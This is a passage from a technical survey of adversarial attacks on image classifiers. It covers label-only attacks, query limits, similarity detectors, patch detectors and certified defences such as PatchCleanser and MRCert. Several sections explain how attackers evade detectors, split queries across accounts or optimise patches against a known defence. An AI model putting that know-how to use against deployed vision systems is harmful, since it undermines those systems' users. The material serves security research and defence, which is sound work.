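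Their attack, GuidedRay, therefore needs at least one picture of the target class. It randomly rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to this picture, then records whether each value in the result is brighter or darker than in the original. The resulting pattern of signs sets a direction, and one query tests a single point in that direction. If the model gives the target label, GuidedRay moves on to the block flips of RayS. Otherwise it makes another variant.

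Variety helps because near-identical patterns tend to fail together. In a trial on CIFAR-10, the chance that at least one pattern worked was 73 per cent for sets of 200 similar patterns and 98 per cent for sets of 200 very different ones. Individual patterns were about equally effective in both kinds of set.

Yuan and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 pictures from each test set. Each cell shows success after 500 and then 5,000 queries. The limit in brackets is the largest change allowed to any value:

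| Model | HopSkipJump | RayS | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (0.03) | 3.5% / 51.8% | 5.2% / 38.9% | 14.4% / 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (0.03) | 0.4% / 16.6% | 0% / 3.0% | 2.3% / 30.4% |
| ImageNet (0.2) | 15.0% / 35.5% | 0% / 0% | 17.1% / 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (0.03) | 0.9% / 1.2% | not given | 1.9% / 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with TRADES (0.03) | 1.1% / 1.3% | not given | 3.1% / 5.7% |

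TRADES is adversarial training with the same kind of penalty as the sTRADES model described earlier. Both defended models stopped about 94 per cent of GuidedRay's attacks within 5,000 queries, while the undefended model stopped 19 per cent.

The ImageNet limit of 0.2 allows changes of up to 51 grey levels, which people would normally notice, yet GuidedRay still failed on most pictures. Most of these failures seem to happen before the refinement starts. With one picture of the target class and 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a working direction on ImageNet in only 42 per cent of cases, hardly more than its final success rate at 5,000. Reducing the difference between the original and target-class pictures to plus and minus signs can lose the target class. HopSkipJump avoids this problem because it starts from the target-class picture itself.

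Having more pictures of the target class matters more than the choice of attack. With 30 pictures, GuidedRay's success on ImageNet rose to 36.2 per cent after 500 queries and 77.4 per cent after 5,000. An attacker can usually find 30 photographs of a common object, so the single-picture results probably understate the risk for such classes.

The paper reports that the one-query test accepted 47 per cent of the ImageNet patterns derived from target-class pictures, which doesn't fit its other figures. A pattern that passes this test reaches the target class, so the share should not exceed the 10.1 per cent found by scanning the whole direction. The two tests may have treated values outside the normal brightness range differently.

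### Limits, random answers and an "unknown" label

A service can cap the number of queries per user. A limit of 1,000 a day would stretch a 20,000-query HopSkipJump attack over 20 days, but would still allow twenty 50-query attacks every day. An attacker with several accounts can also divide the queries among them. The cap most affects honest customers with large photo collections, who may send far more queries than an attacker.

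A service can randomise its answers to make each query less reliable. Hiding or blurring the probabilities hampers attacks that need scores, but not label-only attacks, which never use them. To disrupt a label-only attack, the service must sometimes change the label, and if it does this at random for one query in 20, honest users also get a changed label one time in 20. PopSkipJump, described in the previous section, shows that an attacker who expects such noise can work around it with more queries.

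Adding noise or cropping the picture at random before classification is gentler, since it should seldom change the label of a clear photograph. Ali, Azad and colleagues combined random cropping with a detector in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, and the success rate of a score-based attack fell from 75.5 to 49 per cent. They did not report how much the cropping reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

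A service could also answer "unknown" when the model's highest probability is below, say, 60 per cent. An attacker who has altered a picture of a cat until it scores 55 per cent for "dog" would then have to change it further. But there is still a sharp boundary, now between "unknown" and "dog", and a label-only attack can follow it just as it followed the old one. The defence also leaves some honest users without an answer when they submit unusual but genuine pictures.

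A service can count doubtful answers instead of withholding them, and flag accounts whose pictures keep scoring almost equally for two classes. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, object that an attacker who has reached the boundary is already close to success. This objection applies less to HopSkipJump, which reaches the boundary within its first few dozen queries, when its image still looks very different from the original.

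### How a similarity detector works

Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones, because label-only attacks send many slightly different versions of the same picture, which few honest users have reason to do. Storing and comparing full pictures would be slow, so detectors store short fingerprints.

Blacklight (2022), the usual baseline, rounds pixel values to coarse steps. With a step of 50, for instance, every value from 100 to 149 becomes the same number. It then cuts the rounded picture into short windows, turns each window into a hash (a code that is the same only if the contents are the same), and keeps a random selection of the hashes. If a new picture shares many hashes with an earlier one, Blacklight flags it. HopSkipJump's probes differ so little from one another that almost all of their windows are identical after rounding.

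Frames from a fixed security camera also look nearly identical, so Lee and colleagues added a second check. Their detector first collects runs of similar pictures, using coarser rounding and a secret random offset that makes the rounding harder to predict. Once a run has at least 15 pictures, the detector examines the probability the model gave to the first picture's class each time. The operator can see these probabilities even if users receive only labels. Lee and colleagues expect them to vary without a pattern in a run from an honest user, but they tend to drift in an attack because each query depends on earlier answers. The detector uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test for correlation over time, to distinguish the two cases.

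### False alarms and other costs

To test the detector, Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. They used five attacks, including HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. The table gives averages over all five:

| Detector | Attack queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Honest queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries flagged, ImageNet | Honest queries flagged, ImageNet |
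|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

(The paper also defines both rates as shares of the flagged queries, but they would then have to add up to 100 per cent.)

Most of default Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. Tuning removed them, but the detector then missed a third to a half of the attack queries. The new detector does much better on both false alarms and missed queries, although its false-alarm rate on ImageNet reached 9 per cent in the test with the Boundary Attack. At a rate of 6 per cent, a service receiving a million legitimate queries of this kind a day would flag 60,000 of them, which is far too many if it bans accounts automatically.

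The camera stills in this test were in random order, which removes any natural drift. A slow change of light or a person walking through the scene could make real footage look more like an attack. Lee and colleagues separately tested 100 sequences of successive stills for each of the two models, and the detector flagged none of them. With that many sequences, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent per sequence.

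The detector took an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. This is early enough to catch HopSkipJump before it finishes its first round, but may be too late for an attack like DPAttack, whose successes within a 50-query budget took a median of 20 queries. Lee and colleagues did not test the detector against any attack that fast.

This design needed only about 25 megabytes of memory for ImageNet and roughly 5 milliseconds per query on an ordinary processor, partly because it discards old records. Other detectors need far more. AdvQDet, which compares pictures by their CLIP features, would take about 95 gigabytes to cover a million users with 100 queries each. Another detector clears its history every 24 hours to keep it from growing without limit. With any such record, the service also keeps information derived from its users' pictures.

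Pictures from different classes can look alike too. When Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet on German traffic signs, 91 per cent of 30 km/h signs and 99.5 per cent of 80 km/h signs set off an alarm because they resembled a sign of another class. A stricter threshold cut these figures to 32 and 73 per cent. When AdvQDet raises an alarm, it returns the stored answer for the most similar earlier picture, so an honest user could get the wrong speed limit.

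Ali and colleagues also found that three recent detectors, including AdvQDet, were considerably weaker than their designers had claimed.

### Attacks that need no queries

An attacker who builds an adversarial image on a substitute model can submit it to the target just once. The attacker then stays far below any query limit, and a similarity detector has no earlier version to compare the image with. Ali and colleagues point out that these detectors were not designed for such attacks, and that nobody has systematically tested them against these attacks. In one of their tests, a standard score-based attack, which normally relies on repeated queries, fooled the model behind AdvQDet on 4.5 per cent of pictures, in every case with its first query.

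Random cropping and an "unknown" label apply even to a single picture, and they may stop a change that is fragile or only just crosses the decision boundary. They offer little protection against a patch like the printed toaster sticker, which works at many sizes and positions and gets a confident label from the classifier.

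## Defences and proofs against patches and few-pixel changes

Because a finished patch needs no queries, a defence against it has to work on the image itself. Many defences try to find the patch and blank it out, or filter the whole image. Their designers measure how often this restores the right label. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the classifier's label for a given image.

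### Finding or filtering the patch

*STRAP-ViT* protects vision transformers by checking their tokens, the lists of numbers that represent the squares of a picture. The defence compares each token with the typical token at that position in clean pictures and picks out the 2 to 8 most unusual of about 200. It then distorts these with a random mix of three operations, one of which shrinks large values, so little of the patch's pattern survives. In a test on ImageNet, a 40-by-40-pixel patch cut a transformer's accuracy from 80.5 to 3.6 per cent. With the defence, accuracy on the patched pictures was 78.8 per cent, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.4 points.

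In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) filter the picture before passing it to the transformer. Their filter replaces each pixel with a colour close to those around it, which weakens the sharp contrasts typical of a patch. With a patch covering 1 per cent of the picture in each of the four corners, the filtered model's robust accuracy was 46.3 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent for Smoothed-ViT, the earlier defence they built on. The filtered model's clean accuracy also fell, from 85.1 per cent in the test with one patch to 79.8 per cent in the test with four, which is odd because clean pictures contain no patches.

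Neither result shows what happens when the attacker knows about the defence. Such an attacker can add the detector to the training objective and minimise

−log Pr(target class) + λ × (how unusual the patch looks to the detector)

where λ sets how much weight to give to escaping detection. Subramanya and colleagues used the same trick to keep their patches off heatmaps. If the defence filters the picture, the attacker can include the filter in every training step, just as the original patch attack included rotation and scaling. A test with ready-made patches shows only that the defence stops patches made for undefended models.

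Khanal and colleagues report no attack designed to get past their filter. *STRAP-ViT* includes one, which lowered accuracy by at most 15 per cent. The attacker tried to make patches that looked no more unusual than parts of a clean picture and that still worked after the three distortions. Either property would be enough, because the defence doesn't distort a patch it fails to notice. The paper doesn't make clear whether the attack had to achieve both, which would have made it weaker than necessary. The paper's results for two, three and four patches per picture are also identical to its results for a different, single-patch attack, so at least one set must be a copying error.

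Past results for these defences give reason for caution. *STRAP-ViT* lists an accuracy of 70.6 per cent under attack for Local Gradients Smoothing, an older filter, but *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that found the filter vulnerable.

Detectors can fail on unfamiliar patches even when nobody is trying to evade them. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained detectors on clean pictures and pictures with one of ten ready-made patches. The best detector told clean and patched ImageNet pictures apart with 99 per cent accuracy when tested on the same patch. The best average on the other nine patches was 76.9 per cent, from a detector that had scored about 96 per cent on familiar patches. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the high scores "can provide a false sense of security". The nine unfamiliar patches weren't designed to avoid detection, so accuracy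 would probably be lower against a determined attacker.

Adding random noise to the picture doesn't help either. In the same study, it raised the share of pictures that a ResNet-50 gave the patch's target label from 7 per cent to between 28 and 30 per cent.

### Covering the patch without knowing where it is

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against a patch without having to find it. It covers part of the picture with a blank square, called a mask, and classifies what remains. If the mask hides the whole patch, what remains is an ordinary picture with a hole in it, which the classifier usually still labels correctly. The defender can prepare a set of masks such that, wherever a patch up to a chosen size is placed, at least one mask hides all of it.

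The defence then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one, and add every mask in the set on top of it, one at a time. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

To certify a picture, the developer takes a clean copy with a known correct label and applies every pair of masks to it, including each mask paired with itself. If the classifier gives the correct label every time, no single patch of the permitted size can make the defence return a wrong label. This holds for any pattern in any position, even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence.

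The proof is short. Suppose a picture of a cat has passed the check and an attacker adds a patch. At least one mask, M, hides the patch. With M in place, the attacked picture is identical to the clean picture with M in place, so its label is "cat", and it stays "cat" whichever second mask goes on top. There are three ways the defence can return a label:

- In step 1, all the labels agree. One of them comes from M, so they are all "cat".
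- In step 2, the returned label has survived every second mask. One of these was M, which hid the patch and left a clean picture with two masks on it. The label of that picture is "cat", so the returned label is too.
- In step 3, the defence returns the most common label. If that label were wrong, M would have been one of the masks tested in step 2. It would have passed, and the defence would already have returned "cat".

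### How many masks it takes

The masks have to overlap, or a patch could straddle two of them without either covering it completely. If the patch is p pixels wide and the mask m pixels wide, neighbouring masks can start at most m − p + 1 pixels apart. For a 224-pixel picture, a 32-pixel patch and 64-pixel masks, the limit is 33 pixels. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, which makes six positions in each direction and 36 masks in all.

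There are 36 × 36 = 1,296 ordered pairs of masks, but the order doesn't change the picture, so the developer needs to classify only 666 different versions. With 70-pixel masks, five positions in each direction are enough, which gives 25 masks and 625 ordered pairs. But each mask hides 9.8 per cent of the picture instead of 8.2, so the classifier is more likely to make a mistake.

These checks are for certification. When the system is in use, a clean picture usually needs only the 36 single-mask runs, because they all give the same label. Each mask that gives a different label can require as many as 36 more runs. Xiang and colleagues also describe a version whose worst-case computation grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square. It gives the same guarantee but is less accurate on clean pictures.

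On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9 per cent of clean pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy was 62.1 per cent against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. Earlier certified defences classified only about 55 per cent of clean pictures correctly. Most of them used networks in which each internal feature depends on a small part of the picture. This means a patch can corrupt only a few features, but it also makes whole objects harder for the network to recognise.

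*STRAP-ViT* compares its own 78.8 per cent with PatchCleanser's 62.1 per cent, but its own figure is accuracy against one specific patch, while PatchCleanser's is a lower limit on accuracy against every possible patch of the stated size.

Later work builds on the same algorithm. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) retrains the classifier to improve its certified accuracy. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to a feature map inside the network, so the layers before that point need to run only once. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that give a picture several labels, and still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single-label classifiers.

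### CertMask and its missing proof

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the second round of masks. They arrange the masks so that any possible patch lies hidden under k of them, usually six. The defence classifies the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree and one class appears exactly k times, it returns that class, on the reasoning that those k labels came from the masks that hid the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

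The reported certified accuracies, all with a vision transformer, are much higher than PatchCleanser's:

| Test set and patch area | PatchCleanser | CertMask |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 66.4% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 62.1% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 89.1% | 96.4% |

The paper's theorems don't support these figures, because they prove only that enough masks hide the patch, not that the defence then returns the right label. A certificate has to hold against the strongest possible attacker, who controls the label under every mask that leaves any part of the patch visible.

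In the 2 per cent ImageNet test, the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks. If the picture shows a cat, the six masks that hide the patch give "cat", and the attacker controls the other 1,170 labels. There are at least two ways to defeat the rule:

| Attacker's choice | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Toaster" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second class also appears six times | 6 | 6 | 1,164 | "cat" and "dog" both qualify, and the rule doesn't say which to return |
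| One more mask gives "cat" | 7 | 0 | 1,169 | no class appears exactly six times, so the defence returns "toaster" |

A real patch may not give the attacker such precise control, but the second failure could easily happen by accident. Besides the six masks that hide the patch completely, many others hide all but a thin strip of it. If one of these also restores "cat", the count is no longer six, and the defence returns the most common label. That will usually be the attacker's label, because most masks don't touch the patch.

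Changing the counting rule wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the classifier outputs "cat" under the six masks that hide one corner and "toaster" under all the others. The picture might show a cat with a patch in that corner, or a toaster with a patch elsewhere, designed to produce "cat" under exactly those six masks. The labels are the same in both cases, so any rule based only on single-mask labels must get one of them wrong. PatchCleanser's second round separates the two cases by applying further masks and checking whether the label stays "cat".

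CertMask's figures probably measure how often the classifier gives the right label under every single mask. That would explain why, in one of the paper's own tests, using the same masks six times over gave the same certified accuracy on ImageNet, 78.6 per cent, as using them once. If the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every single mask, a patch can't make all the labels agree on a wrong one. A successful attack would therefore cause a disagreement, so the defence could raise an alarm, but it couldn't guarantee the right answer. An attacker could also trigger that alarm on purpose to stop the system from answering.

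CertMask classifies each picture 1,176 times in this test, while PatchCleanser with 36 masks usually classifies a clean picture 36 times, so CertMask isn't necessarily faster either.

### Certifying a picture that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's check needs a clean picture and its correct label, so it can't tell an operator whether to trust the answer on a new picture. The operator could use the model's own label instead and check whether any pair of masks changes it. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a clean picture passes the original check and a patch then changes the model's label, the patched picture always fails this new check, because masking the patch brings back the original label.

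The MRCert defence uses up to four masks at once. If no pair of masks changes the label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it looks for a mask that gives a label no two further masks change, and returns that label. Another rule deals with pictures that seem to have two patches.

MRCert certifies an apparently clean picture if no three masks change its label. It certifies an apparently attacked picture if there is a mask after which no three further masks change the label. Either certificate covers every picture that differs from the input by at most one patch. If the input carries a patch, the clean original is one of these pictures, so MRCert would give it the same label. The operator therefore knows that the patch has not affected the answer.

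Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet pictures, each with one added patch. They counted only the patched pictures that the unprotected classifier got wrong. MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1 per cent of these with 16-pixel patches and 24.8 per cent with 32-pixel patches, while PatchCURE certified none.

These percentages come from one attack. For a guarantee against all attacks, MRCert can check in advance whether it would correctly label and certify a clean picture and every patched version of it. It could do so for 38.7 per cent of clean pictures with 16-pixel patches and 15.6 per cent with 32-pixel patches. The 38.7 per cent is higher than the 35.1 per cent because it includes pictures on which the patch would not have fooled the classifier.

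The additional masks make an ordinary certificate harder to get:

| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% |

Certifying the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set took MRCert 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

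### Voting on random pixels

Masks of this kind don't work against scattered pixels, because no single square hides them all. Adversarial training against sparse attacks gives some protection but no proof. Levine and Feizi (2019) provide a proof in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* by showing the classifier only a small random selection of pixels at a time.

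The program picks k of the picture's d pixels at random, blanks out the rest and classifies the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label. The classifier has to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one, so the program stores each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing pixel as (0, 0). Black is then (0, 1) and white is (1, 0).

If a selection contains none of the pixels that the attacker changed, it looks the same as it did before the attack and gets the same label. The attacker can therefore influence only the selections that include at least one changed pixel. With ρ changed pixels, their share of all possible selections is

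Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) again counts the ways to choose k pixels out of d. No class can gain or lose more than this share of the votes.

For a CIFAR-10 picture with 1,024 pixels, suppose the program keeps 75 and the attacker changes 5. The chance that a selection misses all five is

(949 × 948 × 947 × 946 × 945) / (1,024 × 1,023 × 1,022 × 1,021 × 1,020) ≈ 0.683

so Δ is 31.7 per cent. If "cat" had more than 81.7 per cent of the votes before the attack, it still has more than half afterwards and must win. A smaller share can be enough if the other votes are spread thinly. With 70 per cent for "cat" and at most 6 per cent for any other class, "cat" keeps at least 38.3 per cent and no rival can exceed 37.7.

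The program can't try every selection, so it estimates the shares from a random sample. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) points out that the certificate then holds only with a chosen level of confidence. More samples raise that confidence. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) gives a deterministic version that avoids this uncertainty.

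Keeping more pixels makes the classifier more accurate but lets the attacker affect more of the votes. On MNIST's 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, accuracy was about 32 per cent with 5 pixels kept and about 97 per cent with 45. With 45, Levine and Feizi could certify more than half of the images against any change to 8 pixels. The attacks they tried needed a median of about 31 pixels, so the true limit for a typical image lies between 8 and about 31.

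On ImageNet, the median certificate covered 16 pixels. That easily includes the one-pixel attack, but not the 50-pixel changes of Sparse-RS.

### Why a patch is easier to certify against

PatchCleanser can certify most ImageNet pictures against a 32-by-32 patch, which contains 1,024 pixels, while the median ImageNet certificate for scattered pixels allows only 16. The larger patch can be easier to certify against because it has far fewer possible positions than there are combinations of scattered pixels.

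On a 32-by-32 picture, a 5-by-5 patch has only 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions, and 25 masks of 10 by 10 pixels are enough to cover them all. Five scattered pixels can be arranged in about 9.3 trillion ways. A mask that hides 100 pixels, in any pattern, covers about 75 million of these arrangements, so the defender would need at least 123,000 such masks to cover them all, and would then have to check the masks in pairs.

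Contiguity also helps a defence that votes. Instead of random pixels, the program can show the classifier one small square block at a time. For a patch m pixels wide and a block s pixels wide, Khanal and colleagues give the share of blocks that the patch can touch as

(m + s − 1)² / (height × width of the picture)

With 9-by-9 blocks that wrap around the edges of a 32-by-32 picture, a 5-by-5 patch touches 169 of the 1,024 blocks, or 16.5 per cent, so the right class needs just over 66.5 per cent of the votes for a certificate. If the program kept 81 random pixels instead, the same number as in a block, the patch would touch about 88 per cent of the selections, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough. Because there are only 1,024 blocks, the program can also try them all instead of sampling.

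The main drawback of this kind of voting, known as smoothing, is lower accuracy. Zhou and colleagues compare three smoothing defences on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches. The defences' clean accuracies range from 69.3 to 71.4 per cent and their certified accuracies from 38.3 to 41.4 per cent. PatchCleanser does much better on both measures because its classifier receives most of the picture rather than a small piece.

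Smoothing can certify an attacked picture, which is one advantage it has over earlier masking defences. If the vote on the patched picture is lopsided enough, neither adding another patch nor removing the existing one could reverse it. Zhou and colleagues found that VOT-CrossCert, a smoothing defence, could guarantee this for 30.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel patches and 12.1 per cent with 32-pixel patches. MRCert's figures were 38.7 and 15.6 per cent.

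Filtered-ViT also votes on pieces of the picture, but it filters the picture first. Each filtered pixel depends on neighbours up to three pixels away, so a patch can affect pieces it doesn't touch. A proof would have to treat the patch as at least six pixels wider and allow for several patches at once. Khanal and colleagues' formula does neither, so their robust accuracies are not certified.

### What the proofs leave out

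A certificate is valid only for the patch size the defender chose. In the example with 64-pixel masks, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers pixels 33 to 96. A 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 sticks out of both by one pixel. The defence might still return the right label, but the proof no longer applies.

Whether a mask covers a patch depends on the patch's shape as well as its area. A strip of 16 by 64 pixels has the same area as a 32-by-32 square, but a 64-pixel mask hides the strip only if the two line up exactly. The thin ring that Ji and colleagues put around the edge of a traffic sign would need a mask as large as the sign. Xiang and colleagues show how to cover all rectangles of a given area, but this takes a different set of masks, which the defender has to choose beforehand.

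With two patches, the defence needs two masks to hide them, and the certificate requires the classifier to give the right label under every combination of four masks. Four 64-pixel masks can hide a third of the picture. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, neither PatchCURE nor VOT-CrossCert could certify a single 224-pixel picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels. The standard guarantee for one square patch also doesn't cover the irregular pieces of IMPACT or the thin strokes of STROKE.

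Masks and randomised ablation give no certified protection against HopSkipJump, because it can change every pixel slightly. A printed patch can also affect pixels outside its edges, either by casting a shadow or through the camera's sharpening and compression. The mask then has to cover those pixels too.

The proofs also don't improve the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures. PatchCleanser's clean accuracy is 83.9 per cent, so it gets about 16 per cent of ImageNet pictures wrong without any attack. It gets another 22 per cent right but can't certify them. Some of those may be safe in practice, since failing the check doesn't mean a working patch exists.

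MRCert can certify a wrong label. If the classifier mistakes a clean picture of a wolf for a dog under every combination of masks, MRCert correctly certifies that no patch has affected the answer "dog".

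## Which attacks the access to a real system allows

No defence covers all three attacks, so anyone protecting a system needs to know which ones an attacker could use against it. That depends on what the attacker can read from the model and what they can change in its input.

### What each attack needs

| | Universal patch | One-pixel attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker reads from the target | Gradients, or nothing if the patch transfers | The probability of one class | The top label |
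| What the attacker alters | A region of the file, or a surface in the scene | One exact pixel of the file | Any value in the file |
| Must know the image beforehand | No | Yes | Yes |
| Queries to the live system | None | 12,400 to 25,600 on average | Thousands if untargeted, tens of thousands if targeted |
| Survives a camera | Often, within the views it was trained for | Very unlikely | Unlikely |

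The patch column describes the attack by Brown and colleagues. The query figures for the one-pixel attack are the averages that Su and colleagues measured on four networks. AlexNet, the only one tested on ImageNet pictures, needed the most queries.

Researchers have photographed many printed patches, but the other two entries in the last row are inferences. A camera blends a single pixel into its neighbours. HopSkipJump stops just past the decision boundary, so a slight disturbance can restore the correct label. In a 2024 talk to security practitioners, Hammel showed this kind of failure with changes computed from gradients. A classifier mistook an altered speed-limit sign for a stop sign in the raw file, but recognised the speed limit again in a phone photograph. Larger changes to a whole picture can still work after being photographed. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart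 Systems*, a survey of 94 attacks, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) note that some printed adversarial images still fool classifiers under different lighting and angles.

### Which change is the smallest

HopSkipJump changes an image much less than the one-pixel attack does, measured by L2 distance. On one CIFAR-10 network, the one-pixel attack shifted each colour value of the pixel by 0.48 on average, which is an L2 distance of about 0.84. Chen and colleagues report a median L2 distance of 0.13 for untargeted HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 after 20,000 queries.

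The next table adds the L-infinity version of HopSkipJump and a hypothetical patch of 7 by 7 pixels, about 5 per cent of the picture, that shifts every colour value by the same 0.48:

| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | 1 | about 0.84 | at least 0.48 |
| HopSkipJump, L2 version | up to 1,024 | 0.13 | not given |
| HopSkipJump, L-infinity version | up to 1,024 | not given | 0.005 |
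| 7-by-7 patch | 49 | about 5.8 | 0.48 |

HopSkipJump's change is about a sixth as large as the one-pixel change in L2 distance and about a hundredth as large in L-infinity distance. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and the one-pixel figure comes from the altered Kaggle pictures, but the gaps are too large for these differences to explain.

This matters when a developer reports that a model is robust "to small changes". A test that lets every value change by up to 0.03 would include the typical HopSkipJump image here, but a good result would not show that the model resists the one-pixel change or the patch.

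### Four systems

An attack is "direct" in this table if the attacker can build it using the target itself or an exact copy. Otherwise it has to transfer from a substitute.

| System | Universal patch | One-pixel attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service, labels with scores | Direct with a score-based search, otherwise by transfer | Direct | Direct |
| Online service, label only | By transfer | Ruled out, except as guesswork | Direct |
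| Camera in a public place | By transfer | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Model with downloadable weights | Direct | Direct | Direct |

**A service that returns scores** is the only remote system on which all three attacks can work directly. The usual way to train a patch requires gradients, but Patch-RS can build a universal patch from scores alone. HopSkipJump doesn't use the scores.

Many services list only the few most likely classes, which can hinder the targeted version of the one-pixel attack more than the untargeted version. The untargeted version tries to lower the probability of the correct class, which starts at the top of the list, so the attacker can watch its score fall. The targeted version tries to raise the probability of a chosen class. If that class is too unlikely to appear on the list, the attacker can't tell which candidate pixel changes raise its probability.

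The changed pixel also has to reach the model intact. If a service shrinks a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph to 224 by 224 by averaging, each pixel the model receives is the average of about 239 uploaded pixels. Turning one of those from black to white moves the average by about one grey level. It works better for an attacker to upload a picture that is already the model's input size, if they can find out what that is, and to save it without lossy compression. Su and colleagues' ImageNet test met both conditions.

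Rate limits like those Chen and colleagues describe slow these attacks only a little. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 queries a minute, their longest runs of 25,000 queries take about 14 minutes. The average one-pixel attack takes 7 to 14 minutes, and making a universal patch with 100,000 queries takes just under an hour. Providers can change both their limits and the scores they return, so a tester should check the provider's current documentation rather than rely on figures from attack papers.

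Fees matter more as the number of pictures grows. At, say, $1 per 1,000 queries, an attack that needs 25,000 queries per picture costs $25. That is cheap for one important picture, but 10,000 pictures would cost $250,000. A universal patch avoids this because the attacker pays for the search only once.

**If a service returns only a label**, an attacker can't run the evolutionary search behind the one-pixel attack, because the search needs the model's scores. The attacker can still try random pixels or work out the change on a substitute model, but neither is promising against a good model because the pixel's position has to be very exact.

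HopSkipJump works just as well when a service hides its probabilities, because it needs only a yes-or-no answer. Dreadnode, a company that sells security-testing tools, recommends the attack for this case in its documentation. The attacker can choose the question. If a service returns several labels for each picture, for example, the question can be whether "cat" has disappeared from the list. The attacker still needs probes large enough to survive rounding in the image file, and has to get past any similarity detector.

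A label-only attacker, who sees no gradients or scores, can also make a sticker that may work through a camera. GRAPHITE, an attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), uses only the predicted class to design a sticker for one particular object, so the sticker isn't universal. The attack tests the design under random changes of view, by default 100 of them with rotations of up to 30 degrees, and allows 20,000 queries for one stage alone.

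When the system's camera is in a public place, the attacker controls the scene but not the image file. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) distinguishes attacks that change the object, such as putting a patch on a stop sign, from attacks that interfere with the camera, such as placing a transparent film in front of the lens. Guesmi and colleagues consider this kind of attacker more realistic than one who can access the sensor's data.

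The one-pixel attack and HopSkipJump both require changes to the image file between the sensor and the model. An intruder who can make those changes could often replace the whole picture, which is simpler. Running HopSkipJump by holding printed pictures up to the camera isn't practical. Even at ten seconds per attempt, 25,000 attempts would take 69 hours, and no printer could reproduce the tiny differences between the pictures. The attacker also may not see the model's labels, which HopSkipJump needs.

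The remaining attack is the patch. Without the model's weights, the attacker must rely on transfer, which the tests by Pintor and colleagues suggest is much better at causing some error than at producing a chosen label. An attacker who can buy the same camera does better to test designs on it at home, with no query limit and nobody watching.

An attacker may gain write access to a model's input just by buying advertising space. HEART's *Overview*, a guide to testing with patches, describes a roadside billboard that shifted a driving model's predicted steering angle by up to 17 degrees. The result doesn't carry over directly to classifiers, because that model predicts an angle, not a class, but the attacker's access is the same.

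**If the model's weights can be downloaded**, all three attacks work on the attacker's own copy, where no provider can count or inspect the queries. HopSkipJump is rarely the attacker's best choice here, because white-box attacks find adversarial images closer to the original with far less computation. It is more useful for testing whether a model resists gradient-based attacks only because its gradient is obscured.

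An attack built on a downloaded copy of a model is direct only if the deployed model is identical. Companies often train a downloaded model further on their own pictures, which moves its decision boundaries and makes the attack a transfer attack. A HopSkipJump image is especially likely to fail after this training because it lies so close to the original boundary. The attacker can move the image further past that boundary, but this makes the alteration more visible.

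### What "black-box" means in testing toolkits

Developers usually run these attacks from a library, and they can't always tell from its labels which of the four cases an attack fits. The ART library contains all three attacks. Its entry for HopSkipJump describes a black-box attack that needs only the final class, but its entries for the pixel attack and the patch don't state what access the attacker needs.

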